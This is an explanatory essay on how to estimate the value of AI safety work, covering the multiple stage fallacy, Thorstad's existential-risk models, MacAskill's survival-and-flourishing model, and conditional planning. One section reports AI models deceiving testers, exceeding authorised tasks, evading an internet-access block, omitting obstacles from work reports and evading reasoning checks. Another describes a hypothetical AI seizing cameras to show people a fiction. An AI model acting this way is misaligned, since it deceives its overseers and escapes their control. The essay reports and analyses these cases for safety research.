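Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, named this worry the "multiple stage fallacy". *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a 2016 post by the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk), quotes his account of what goes wrong. People multiply unconditional probabilities. Even when they know the chain rule, they don't update enough when they imagine that an earlier stage has succeeded. They overlook other ways of reaching the same result. They also tend to assign middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages drives the product towards zero, which gives a sceptic a motive to lengthen the list.

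Yudkowsky's main example was an article by the forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by what he already believed about Trump. Silver should have asked what he would believe after watching Trump win everything up to March.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the criticism to Carlsmith. If someone gives each of *n* stages a "reasonably uncertain" probability of about a half, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ, or 12.5% for three stages and 1.6% for six. Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% mostly reflects this habit. His own estimates give that some support, since he reached 77% with three stages and 69% with six even though he was on guard against the fallacy.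 Carlsmith's two versions agree closely, but he deliberately made them consistent, so their agreement doesn't count against the charge.

The chain rule is a theorem, so if a total is too low, either one of the numbers is wrong or the estimate leaves out a route to the outcome. Long conjunctions are improbable unless each step is close to certain. Ten steps at 0.9 each give a total of about 0.35. In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of being struck by lightning during a shark attack, shortly after winning the lottery. Someone who refused to split that prediction into parts would miss how unlikely it is.

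jefftk also defends the staged method. Yudkowsky had attacked his estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, but he had made every probability in it conditional on the earlier steps. He also points out that businesses use the method all the time to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, and that it does fairly well. That success may not carry over to AI safety, though. A business can measure the completion rate at each step among the people who reached it, so its numbers are conditional automatically. Nobody has a record of how often developers adopt methods that would avert a catastrophe.

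Soares recommends making the later probabilities more extreme. If a surprising prediction passes its first two stages, some factor is probably helping it succeed, and the same factor will probably help it pass the rest. Carlsmith replied that a good argument should state that factor as a separate premise. In the Trump example, the premise might be that he is a very effective campaigner. The two-world example does the same with carefulness by treating the careful and careless worlds separately, so that simple multiplication gives the right answer within each.

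Some correlations are harder to deal with because they come from how the estimator formed their views. Carlsmith doubts that the technical difficulty of making AI safe has much to do with how soon powerful AI arrives. But he may have learned about both from the same people, and if they prove right about one, he should trust them more about the other. The two probabilities should then move together, although neither fact causes the other. Carlsmith was already inclined to accept a stronger correlation for the fifth premise. He told Soares that he was thinking of revising his 40% estimate, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may end in full disempowerment more often than that.

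The choice of which outcome to split into stages also affects the total. Soares offers an argument in which survival needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would get a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, from numbers just as moderate as Carlsmith's. Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't strictly need all three, since even a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. For any list of conditions, including the standard example's, the product of their probabilities is too low if the benefit could still arrive when one of them fails.

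### When there is more than one route

The chance that at least one of two routes succeeds is the sum of their chances minus the chance that both succeed. In the standard example, there is a 0.09 chance that the world needs the programme and its method fails. Suppose that in those futures the research still has a 0.02 chance of exposing the danger so clearly that companies hold back and avoid the catastrophe. This second route adds 0.09 × 0.02 = 0.0018. It applies only when the method fails, so the two routes can't both succeed and there is nothing to subtract. The programme's chance of making the difference therefore rises from 0.005 to 0.0068.

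A second route to adoption has a similar effect. If developers would reject the method half the time, but a law would reverse 30% of those rejections, the chance of adoption is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The programme's chance of producing the benefit by the original route is then 0.0065.

Only routes that run through the programme count here, since the chance of a need already allows for what other teams would do.

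Correlation has the opposite effect on alternative routes, lowering the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose voluntary adoption and legal compulsion each have a 0.9 chance of success in the careful world and 0.1 in the careless one. Treating the routes as independent, each with its average chance of 0.5, gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for the chance that at least one succeeds. The correct figure is the average of 0.99 and 0.19, which is 0.59. It is lower because the second route is most likely to succeed in the world where the first would probably have been enough.

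Listing many routes to a benefit can also lead to the reverse of the multiple stage fallacy, as the title of the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. Ten independent routes with a chance of 0.1 each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. A supporter who is reluctant to assign a far-fetched route a probability as low as 0.01 can make almost any benefit look likely by listing enough routes.

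For the same reason, Carlsmith treats his product as a lower bound. For instance, somebody might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases, but Soares thinks Carlsmith's way of splitting up the problem has made the estimate much too low.

### Adoption in 2026

Several decisions in 2026 give some evidence of what AI companies do when safety requires sacrifices, and so of whether the standard example's 0.5 probability of adoption is realistic.

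In February Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes the adoption of a costly safety measure depend on how close the race is. A close race probably also leaves less time to find dangerous faults, so adoption may become less likely as the need for it grows, which is the pattern that lowered the answer to 0.0018.

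In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety involves "a trade-off". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become more persistent on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Mint also reports that earlier that month, after an agent in training got around a block on internet access, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had taken further precautions.

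OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's safety report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading checks on its written reasoning. Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and the delay doesn't seem to have fixed it, although OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

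The record on outside scrutiny is also mixed. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements giving four organisations access to some of its researchers' internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but judges that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

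This record fits a chance of adoption of 0.5, but it fits many other values almost as well. Suppose the policy change, the shelved model, its successor and the evaluators count as four independent trials, with two adoptions and two failures. Someone who initially considered every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely would now be 90% confident that it lies between about 0.19 and 0.81. In the standard example, the corresponding range for the programme's chance of making the difference is 0.0019 to 0.0081. The true uncertainty is greater, and may be impossible to quantify, because three of the four cases come from one company and it is unclear how to score a half-kept pledge.

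The chain rule requires the probability that a method is adopted given that a catastrophe is coming and the method would prevent it, which these cases also don't measure. OpenAI's own tests exposed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and holding the model back delayed a product. Averting a catastrophe might require a company to give up far more, and the danger might not show up in tests. But a serious accident could persuade companies to make sacrifices that they would refuse today.

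## What if the benefit depends on what happens after the catastrophe is averted?

The programme in the standard example has an expected benefit of 0.005*V*, where *V* is the value of averting the catastrophe. *V* depends on what happens next. Averting the catastrophe gains about a hundred years if humanity destroys itself in the next century, but a million years if humanity lasts that long. Jones's model avoids this question by counting only people already alive, but many arguments for safety work rely on the enormous number of people who might live later.

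### The Simple Model

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the people most worried about extinction have the least reason to expect astronomical benefits from preventing it. He starts with a model from the philosopher Toby Ord, which he calls the Simple Model. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of existential catastrophe, *r*. It also assumes that every such catastrophe is extinction, after which nothing of value happens.

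Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this century and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the world is therefore

*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% per century, the world is worth 4*v*, or four centuries like this one. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. This raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Survivors get *v* for this century, and then face the same prospects as before, which are worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. These add up to *v*/*r*, so the gain is

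*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 0.02, and survival is then worth 5*v*. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth raises the chance by only 0.002, but survival is worth 50*v*. Both cuts are worth 0.1*v*. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut saves the world more often, but the world doesn't last as long afterward. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only *v*.

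In the standard example, the programme cuts the risk from 10% to 9.5%, so *f* is 0.05. If every later century also carries a 10% risk, *V* is 10*v* and the programme is worth 0.05*v*.

This is far from astronomical, but still large. With 8 billion people alive throughout the century, *v* is 800 billion years of life and 0.05*v* is 40 billion. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) uses a benchmark of roughly $100 for each year of life added by the best global health programmes. At that price, the safety programme would be worth funding at any cost up to $4 trillion.

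The size of *V* matters more when a programme is unlikely to make the difference. A $1 billion programme has to save 10 million years of life, on average, to match global health work. If *V* is 10*v*, the programme needs at least a 1 in 800,000 chance of making the difference. If *V* is 1,000*v*, a 1 in 80 million chance is enough, although some philosophers deny that such tiny chances should count in full.

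### Changing the assumptions

Halving a 20% risk is probably harder than halving a 2% risk, so a proportional cut may be the wrong thing to measure. But if the cut is measured in percentage points, the work is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.001 × *v*/*r*, which is 0.005*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 0.2%. The value still can't exceed *v*, because a risk can't be cut by more than 100%.

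Later centuries might also be better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. Thorstad works out what happens if the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, or to the square or cube of that number. Cubic growth might come from settling space in all directions at a steady speed. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

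| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* |

Growth makes survival more valuable at every level of risk, but much more so when the risk is low. If the risk is 20%, humanity probably won't last long enough to enjoy much of the growth.

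The timing of growth therefore matters greatly, and models in which value grows smoothly from today may miss the most important possibility. Critics point out that later centuries could achieve a billion times as much as this one, or more, and that the change could come quickly. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century forever, but after three centuries the value of a century jumps to a million times *v* and stays there. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth about 51,000*v*. If the same jump comes after fifty centuries, the cut is worth about 1.5*v*. So if enormous growth is close, survival can be worth far more than a few centuries like ours, even under constant high risk. Thorstad accepts that timing matters but doubts that rapid expansion will begin soon.

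A longer-lasting reduction in risk helps less than one might expect. Removing all risk for the next *N* centuries is worth *Nv*. Cutting the risk by a fraction *f* in every century, for ever, is worth

*f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*

If the risk is 20%, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five ninths of *v*, and permanently cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45*v*. The value grows without limit as *f*, the fraction of the risk removed, approaches 1, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that would permanently eliminate existential risk.

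### Three mistakes in earlier estimates

These results conflict with some well-known estimates of what safety work is worth. Thorstad traces the difference to three mistakes.

The first mistake is to confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over all periods. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in all. He inferred that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth at least 10⁸ lives. That follows if the cut is to the cumulative risk, so that humanity gains a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting the whole billion years. But to have even that chance of surviving all ten million centuries, humanity needs an average risk of no more than about two in a million per century, around a hundred thousand times lower than the 15–20% that many pessimists give for this century.

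The second mistake is ignoring background risk, the risk that people saved from one catastrophe will die in another. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its size in every century. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their three methods of estimating the biological risk gave a cost of $18–50 per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that if the total risk from all sources is 20% per century, the cost rises to $7,100–20,000, or to $35,000–100,000 if the spending reduces biological risk only in this century. If the total risk is 1% per century, the cost is $18–50 for a reduction in every century and $1,800–5,000 for a reduction only in this one.

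Finally, many estimates assume that humanity will fill all the space available to it. Most demographers expect the population to peak at no more than 11 or 12 billion by 2100 and then shrink. In one projection, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20–30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. Thirty billion is less than four times the number of people alive today, so the case for preventing extinction would then rest mostly on a few generations.

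Even a future of space settlement looks less valuable when population growth is modeled realistically. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending $1 million on reducing extinction risk with spending it on global health. He assumed humanity would eventually spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and found that reducing extinction risk was better if the risk in later centuries stayed below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad finds that this threshold drops to about 0.15% if each colony needs a thousand years to fill up before sending out new settlers.

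The population estimates are the least secure of these corrections for AI. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his demographic estimates because their numbers might follow quite different rules. The other two corrections depend on how much risk humanity faces later. For example, if humanity has an even chance of surviving the rest of the billion years after getting through this century, then cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ raises the chance of lasting to the end by half of 10⁻⁸, and Bostrom's estimate is too high by a factor of only two.

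### The time of perils

The *time of perils* is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself before it learns to control that power.

Suppose the peril lasts *N* centuries with a risk of *r* in each, and the risk then falls permanently to a lower level, *s*. A safe world is worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*, by the same formula as before. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then

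*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The first term is the value the cut adds during the peril, which is always less than *v*. The second is the value it adds afterwards. The cut saves the world with probability *fr*, but the saved world must still survive the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries before it is safe.

With *r* at 20%, *s* at 0.1% and *f* at 10%, a safe world is worth 999*v*. If the peril lasts only this century, the first term is 0.02*v* and the second is 0.1 × 0.2 × 999*v* = 19.98*v*, so the cut is worth 20*v*. The cut is worth only about 8.3*v* if the peril lasts five centuries, because the saved world then has a 41% chance of surviving the other four.

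| Length of the peril | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0*v* | 20.0*v* | 200*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3.0*v* |
| Risk never falls | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

So survival has a very high value only if the peril is short and the later risk is very low. (For a two-century peril and a later risk of 0.1%, the text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160*v*, but its formula and table give 16*v*.)

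If the peril is short, the conclusion that pessimism weakens the case for safety work is also reversed. The second term depends on *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1), which is largest when *r* is 1/*N*. If the peril lasts one century, the same proportional cut in risk is always more valuable when the risk is higher. If it lasts five, the value of the cut rises until the risk reaches about 20% per century and then falls, because a world in that much danger will probably suffer a catastrophe later anyway.

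Reducing a risk for much less than a century can be very valuable if the danger is temporary too. Arvo Muñoz Morán, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, has extended the model to risks that change from year to year and to reductions that last for any length of time. A law restricting AI computing power, for example, might last only five years before the next government repeals it. Muñoz Morán's *Technical Report* describes a case in which the annual risk is 0.22% for a century, which adds up to about 20%, and then 0.01% until the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for just the first five years adds about 29 years of human existence, if every year has the same value. If the annual risk instead stayed at 0.22% throughout, the same measure would add only about 2.5 years.

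Some critics object on statistical grounds to the assumption of constant risk. Nobody knows how high the risk is, and a world that survives ten more centuries was probably safer than it looked. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, and stays the same in every century. After ten centuries of survival, the probability of the lower figure rises from 50% to 90%. At the outset, the expected value of the world is the average of 4*v* and 999*v*, or about 500*v*, whereas a known risk of 10% per century would make it 9*v*.

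In this example, uncertainty doesn't make the cut in risk more valuable, though the critics are right that it makes the future more valuable. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* whichever risk level is true. Multiplying the average reduction in risk by the average value of survival gives about 5*v*, which is fifty times too high. It combines the danger of one possible world with the long future of the other, the same error as multiplying the average probabilities of correlated conditions. The cut can be very valuable only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

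### Why might the danger end?

Pessimists usually say the risk is high because new technology has given humanity new ways to destroy itself. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so they need a reason to expect the risk to fall, in this example by a factor of two hundred. Thorstad examines three possible reasons.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more united or giving more weight to future generations. Thorstad thinks the argument lacks detail. If the world united, a government that now has 5% of the world's people would have only twenty times as many to protect, and India and China each have more than 15% already. Political reforms can make governments more patient, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

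The second reason is economic. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose from extinction, so the best policy moves workers and research into safety. If this shift is quick enough, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but doubts that it applies to the largest risks. Pessimists mostly attribute those risks to technology, and the proofs may not hold if technology replaces consumption as the source of risk. Safety research can also create dangers. For instance, a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. Finally, the model describes what societies ought to spend on safety, but each country would prefer to leave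 the cost to others.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with about 1 in 6 for all existential risks. Thorstad thinks a hostile superintelligence, or a group able to kill everyone on Earth, would probably be able to reach Mars too. Settlements around distant stars might offer real protection, but humanity won't build them for a very long time.

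*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), an earlier version of the argument, concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. *High risk, low reward* concludes only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. That fits the evidence better, since finding gaps in three arguments doesn't show that the danger will continue.

### Would aligned AI end the danger?

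Thorstad also mentions the argument that matters most for AI safety work, that AI itself could end the peril, but leaves it for another occasion because it raises too many further questions.

The argument is that a superintelligent AI that does what it should could detect new pathogens early, develop defences against them and enforce bans on dangerous weapons much more reliably than any government. It might keep doing so for a very long time, since a machine can preserve its goals and copy itself. The danger from AI could also be largely a one-off, because once a trustworthy superintelligence exists, any later rogue system has to defeat an opponent that had a head start. If all this is right, AI safety work has a benefit that preventing an asteroid impact doesn't, because the success that averts the catastrophe also makes later centuries safe.

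Keeping the risk of catastrophe low for millions of years requires far more than averting an AI catastrophe. AI systems would have to keep good goals throughout that time and cooperate with systems in distant settlements. A system that follows its developers' instructions will be only as careful as they are. Humanity might also avoid an AI catastrophe by never building superintelligence, in which case other dangers would remain and superintelligence could not help reduce them.

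The argument can make a difference even if we aren't certain that AI would end the peril. Let *q* be the probability that, if humanity survives this century, the risk falls permanently from 20% to 0.1%, and suppose that otherwise it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.1*v* + 19.9*qv*. Raising *q* from zero to 0.5% about doubles this value. At a *q* of 10% it is about 2.1*v*, and at 50% about 10*v*.

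Thorstad agreed with his critics that a modest probability of a strong enough time of perils would restore an astronomical value on many assumptions. But he thought that the probability should start very low, perhaps below one in a million, because few quantities rise sharply, fall almost to zero and stay there for ever. His critics replied that a sudden rise is surprising too. Humanity's long survival suggests that the risk was low for most of its history, so if the risk is high now, a return to low risk isn't obviously less likely than permanent danger. Assigning a probability below one in a million seems far too confident when the outcome depends on technologies that nobody has built. But rejecting an extremely low *q* doesn't give us a reason to choose 10% or 50%.

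Thorstad's remark about permanence is stronger than his estimate of the starting probability. Suppose the risk falls to 0.1% after this century but returns to 20% in one of every ten centuries. A safe world is then worth about 47*v* instead of 999*v*, and the cut is worth about 1*v* instead of 20*v*. An AI that made most centuries safe but occasionally failed would lose nearly all the benefit.

### Surviving and flourishing

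The value of averting a catastrophe depends on how good the later centuries are, as well as how many there are. For example, an AI powerful enough to keep humanity safe forever might also leave a few people, or no one, in permanent control. Humanity would survive, but its future might be worth a small fraction of what it could have been.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays arguing that improving the future is roughly as urgent as ensuring survival, models this by treating the value of the future as approximately *S* × *F*. *S* (surviving) is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. *F* (flourishing) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. "Best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the futures one thinks possible, weighted by probability. Any event that makes it nearly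 certain that the future will be worth less than 0.1% of the best feasible one counts as a failure to survive, even if people are still alive.

Raising *S* adds the increase times *F* to the value of the future, and raising *F* adds the increase times *S*. MacAskill illustrates this with *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, which makes the future worth 0.08. One more percentage point of survival adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, while one more point of flourishing adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, eight times as much. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the value to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 without reducing the risk would have the same effect, since 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1.

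The same rule holds for any product. The marginal value of each factor is the product of the others. In the standard example, the programme's chance of making the difference is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5. Raising the method's chance of working by one percentage point adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to this, and raising the chance of adoption by one point adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A percentage point is worth most on the smallest factor, though it may also cost most there. If any other factor is zero, improving this one achieves nothing. (A greater need also makes the programme more valuable, but that is no reason to want one.)

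The rule also shows how much Thorstad's argument and the *S* × *F* model have in common. MacAskill and Philip Trammell derive the model from a product of three factors in the *Supplement* (2025) published by Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works. They assume that present actions can't change the third factor, which is the probability of surviving later centuries given survival in this one. It therefore multiplies the value of every option equally, and they can leave it out when they compare options. On that assumption, high later risk affects the choice between helping people today and raising either *S* or *F*, but not the choice between raising *S* and raising *F*. The assumption is wrong for alignment work if aligned AI would end the peril, because that work could then raise the chance of later survival as well as *S*.

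### How good are the worlds that need saving?

When *S* and *F* are correlated, the value of a gain in *S* depends on how good the future is in the worlds that the work saves. Forethought gives an example with two equally likely worlds. In a well-run world, *F* is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run world, *F* is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, *F* is 10% and the risk is 20%, the same as in MacAskill's example. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, the world is badly run with probability 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02) = 0.95. The expected *F* in a saved world is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so a gain in survival is worth about a fifth of what one would calculate from the average *F*.

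The correlation could run the other way, with greater danger accompanying a more valuable future. If computers can run intelligent software very efficiently, powerful AI may arrive suddenly and be more dangerous, but a good future could also contain much more value. Forethought considers this argument weaker but admits that the point is debatable.

The loss from extinction may also be smaller than it seems if another species or civilisation would take humanity's place. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation if humans alone died out. This possibility matters more for pandemics than for AI, since a rogue AI could prevent any successor from arising.

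### Objections to the model

Some critics consider an 80% chance of survival far too optimistic, especially given how hard it may be to align superintelligent AI. A lower chance would weaken the comparison but not necessarily reverse it. Fully solving the problem of flourishing would add *S*(1 − *F*), and fully solving the problem of survival would add *F*(1 − *S*). With *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, these are 0.72 and 0.02, a ratio of 36. With *S* = 0.3 the ratio is still almost 4, and flourishing remains the larger problem as long as *S* is greater than *F*.

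Disputing *F* is a stronger objection. Some people expect that a world that solves alignment will achieve most of the value of the best feasible future, because nearly everyone with time to think would want others to flourish. If *S* is 0.5 and *F* is 0.8, survival is the larger problem by a factor of four. MacAskill argues that *F* is low because a nearly ideal future is a small target that people are unlikely to aim at accurately. Both sides are estimating the value of societies that nobody has seen, so any particular figure for *F* deserves little confidence.

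We also can't infer how easy a problem is to solve from its size. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against giving priority to flourishing. People have strong selfish reasons to prevent their own deaths but few reasons to care how distant galaxies are governed, and some may oppose reforms such as rights for AI systems. One company can pay for alignment research, whereas rules for dividing up outer space need agreement between governments. Many of these decisions will come late in the development of AI, when advanced systems can do much of the thinking, so work done now may be irrelevant.

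Forethought replies that AI safety looked hopeless a decade ago and became manageable after people spent years doing basic research and founding organisations. Researchers could work on early versions of the later problems, such as which values to give today's AI systems. The history of AI safety is some evidence that neglected fields can become tractable, but it is one of the successes, and fields that never got anywhere are easy to overlook. New fields also take years to build, and Forethought accepts that the case for this work is stronger if human-level AI is at least three years away.

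Forethought guesses that flourishing is a problem about 100 times larger than averting catastrophe. It also guesses that flourishing is 10–100 times more neglected and 10–100 times less tractable, so these roughly cancel out. Taken literally, the guesses imply that work on flourishing is 10 to 1,000 times as valuable. Forethought concludes much more cautiously that the two kinds of work have at least comparable priority, which seems right given how rough the guesses are.

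A funder can avoid some of the guesswork by comparing what the next dollar would achieve. If survival (*S*) is 0.8 and flourishing (*F*) is 0.1, their gaps from 1 are 0.2 and 0.9. Spending on flourishing is then better if the share of the flourishing gap it closes is more than 1/36 of the share of the survival gap the same money would close. If *F* is only 0.019 in the worlds that need saving, removing all the risk adds 0.0038 to expected value instead of 0.02, and the threshold falls to about 1/190.

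## Should one plan only for the worlds in which the work can matter?

Some safety researchers plan only for worlds in which alignment is solvable. If it is hopeless, they reason, nothing they do will matter, so they ask what would help most if it can be solved. They are choosing by conditional value, the expected value of an option assuming that certain conditions hold. This often leads to the same choice as ordinary expected value, but it can lead to a different one when another option would do good in the worlds that the assumption leaves out.

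### When a world can be ignored

Let *A* and *B* be two options and *w* a possible world, meaning one way that the facts outside the chooser's control might turn out. The difference in expected value between the options is

EV(*A*) − EV(*B*) = Σ P(*w*) × [V(*A*, *w*) − V(*B*, *w*)]

Each world contributes to the difference in expected value between two options by its probability times the gap between the options in that world. Leaving out a world with nonzero probability doesn't change the total exactly when both options do equally well there, however good or bad that world is. One can leave out a world in which everyone dies whichever option one picks, and also a world in which everyone is safe either way. With three or more options, a world can be left out of the whole comparison only if all of them do equally well in it.

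Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1, gives the difference in conditional value. This makes the difference larger but can't change its sign. In the standard example, three of the four states drop out and the programme is worth *V* in the fourth, but its cost should still be compared with 0.005*V*. The funder pays that cost in every state, so no state drops out once money is included.

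*V* is itself a conditional value, as *Which World Gets Saved* points out, because it depends on which worlds the programme saves.

### An agenda and a campaign

Suppose that alignment is easy with probability 0.3 and hard with probability 0.7. A funder can pay for either a research agenda or a campaign to slow down AI development. The agenda raises the chance of survival by one percentage point if alignment is easy and does nothing if it is hard. The campaign raises it by 0.4 points in both cases because extra time helps a little.

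| Percentage points of survival added | Easy world (0.3) | Hard world (0.7) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Slowdown campaign | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Agenda minus campaign | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

A funder who assumes the easy world will choose the agenda, which gains 1 point there to the campaign's 0.4, but one who counts both worlds will choose the campaign, which gains 0.4 points in expectation to the agenda's 0.3. The agenda's supporters are right that their work makes no difference in the hard world, so they can ignore that world when they compare the agenda with doing nothing, but not when they compare it with the campaign, which does make a difference there. A funder who chooses the agenda has a 0.7 chance of giving up the 0.4 points the campaign would have gained.

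The agenda is the better choice if the chance of the easy world is above 0.4. A planner who assumes the easy world treats that chance as 1 when it is really 0.3.

The result also depends on whether the campaign helps in the hard world. If alignment is so hard that a few more years would achieve nothing, neither option gains anything there, and the agenda comes out ahead, 0.3 to 0.12. So people who agree that alignment is probably hard can still disagree about slowing down if they have different views of what researchers could do with the extra time.

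### Reasons to assume the favourable case

Once a team has committed to the agenda, it should make most of its research decisions as if alignment were easy. No version of the agenda achieves anything if alignment is hard, so the team should choose the version that would do best if alignment is easy.

A large field can support such a team even if the campaign is the better first choice. Suppose the first million dollars spent on the campaign adds 0.4 points but the second adds only 0.2. The second million should then go to the agenda, where its expected gain is 0.3. The agenda's researchers can assume the easy world in their daily work because others are preparing for the hard one.

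Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes a bet of this kind in *My research methodology* (2021). He looks for training methods for which he can't think of a plausible story where the AI ends up strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. In one simple method, an AI predicts what cameras would show after each possible plan, then carries out the plan whose predicted video people like best. Christiano's story is that the AI finds a plan to quietly take over the cameras and show people a convincing fiction. He doesn't know whether this would happen, but he rejects the method and looks for another because it plausibly could. He can go through many ideas quickly this way, since he doesn't have to build anything.

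Christiano put his chance of finding a method that survives such stories at 25–50%, and thought that high enough to gamble on. He also expected to learn something if he failed, by identifying simple cases in which misalignment looks unavoidable. But he thought it roughly as likely as not that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experimental work would matter, so he wanted the field to do theoretical and experimental work at the same time. He assumed that theory could succeed when he chose his own work, but didn't ask everyone else to assume it.

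He also made few convenient assumptions about AI, so a method had to work no matter what neural networks learned. But if all his methods failed, he might add an assumption about the world that made alignment possible and then discard any story that violated it. A researcher can defend one such assumption fairly easily, but making a habit of adding them is more dangerous.

### "Death with Dignity"

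In an April 2022 post, Yudkowsky attacked this habit and half-jokingly announced a new "Death with Dignity" strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, he claims that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable strategy, that people should try to maximise the log odds of survival, and that thinking in terms of "dying with dignity" will help them do so.

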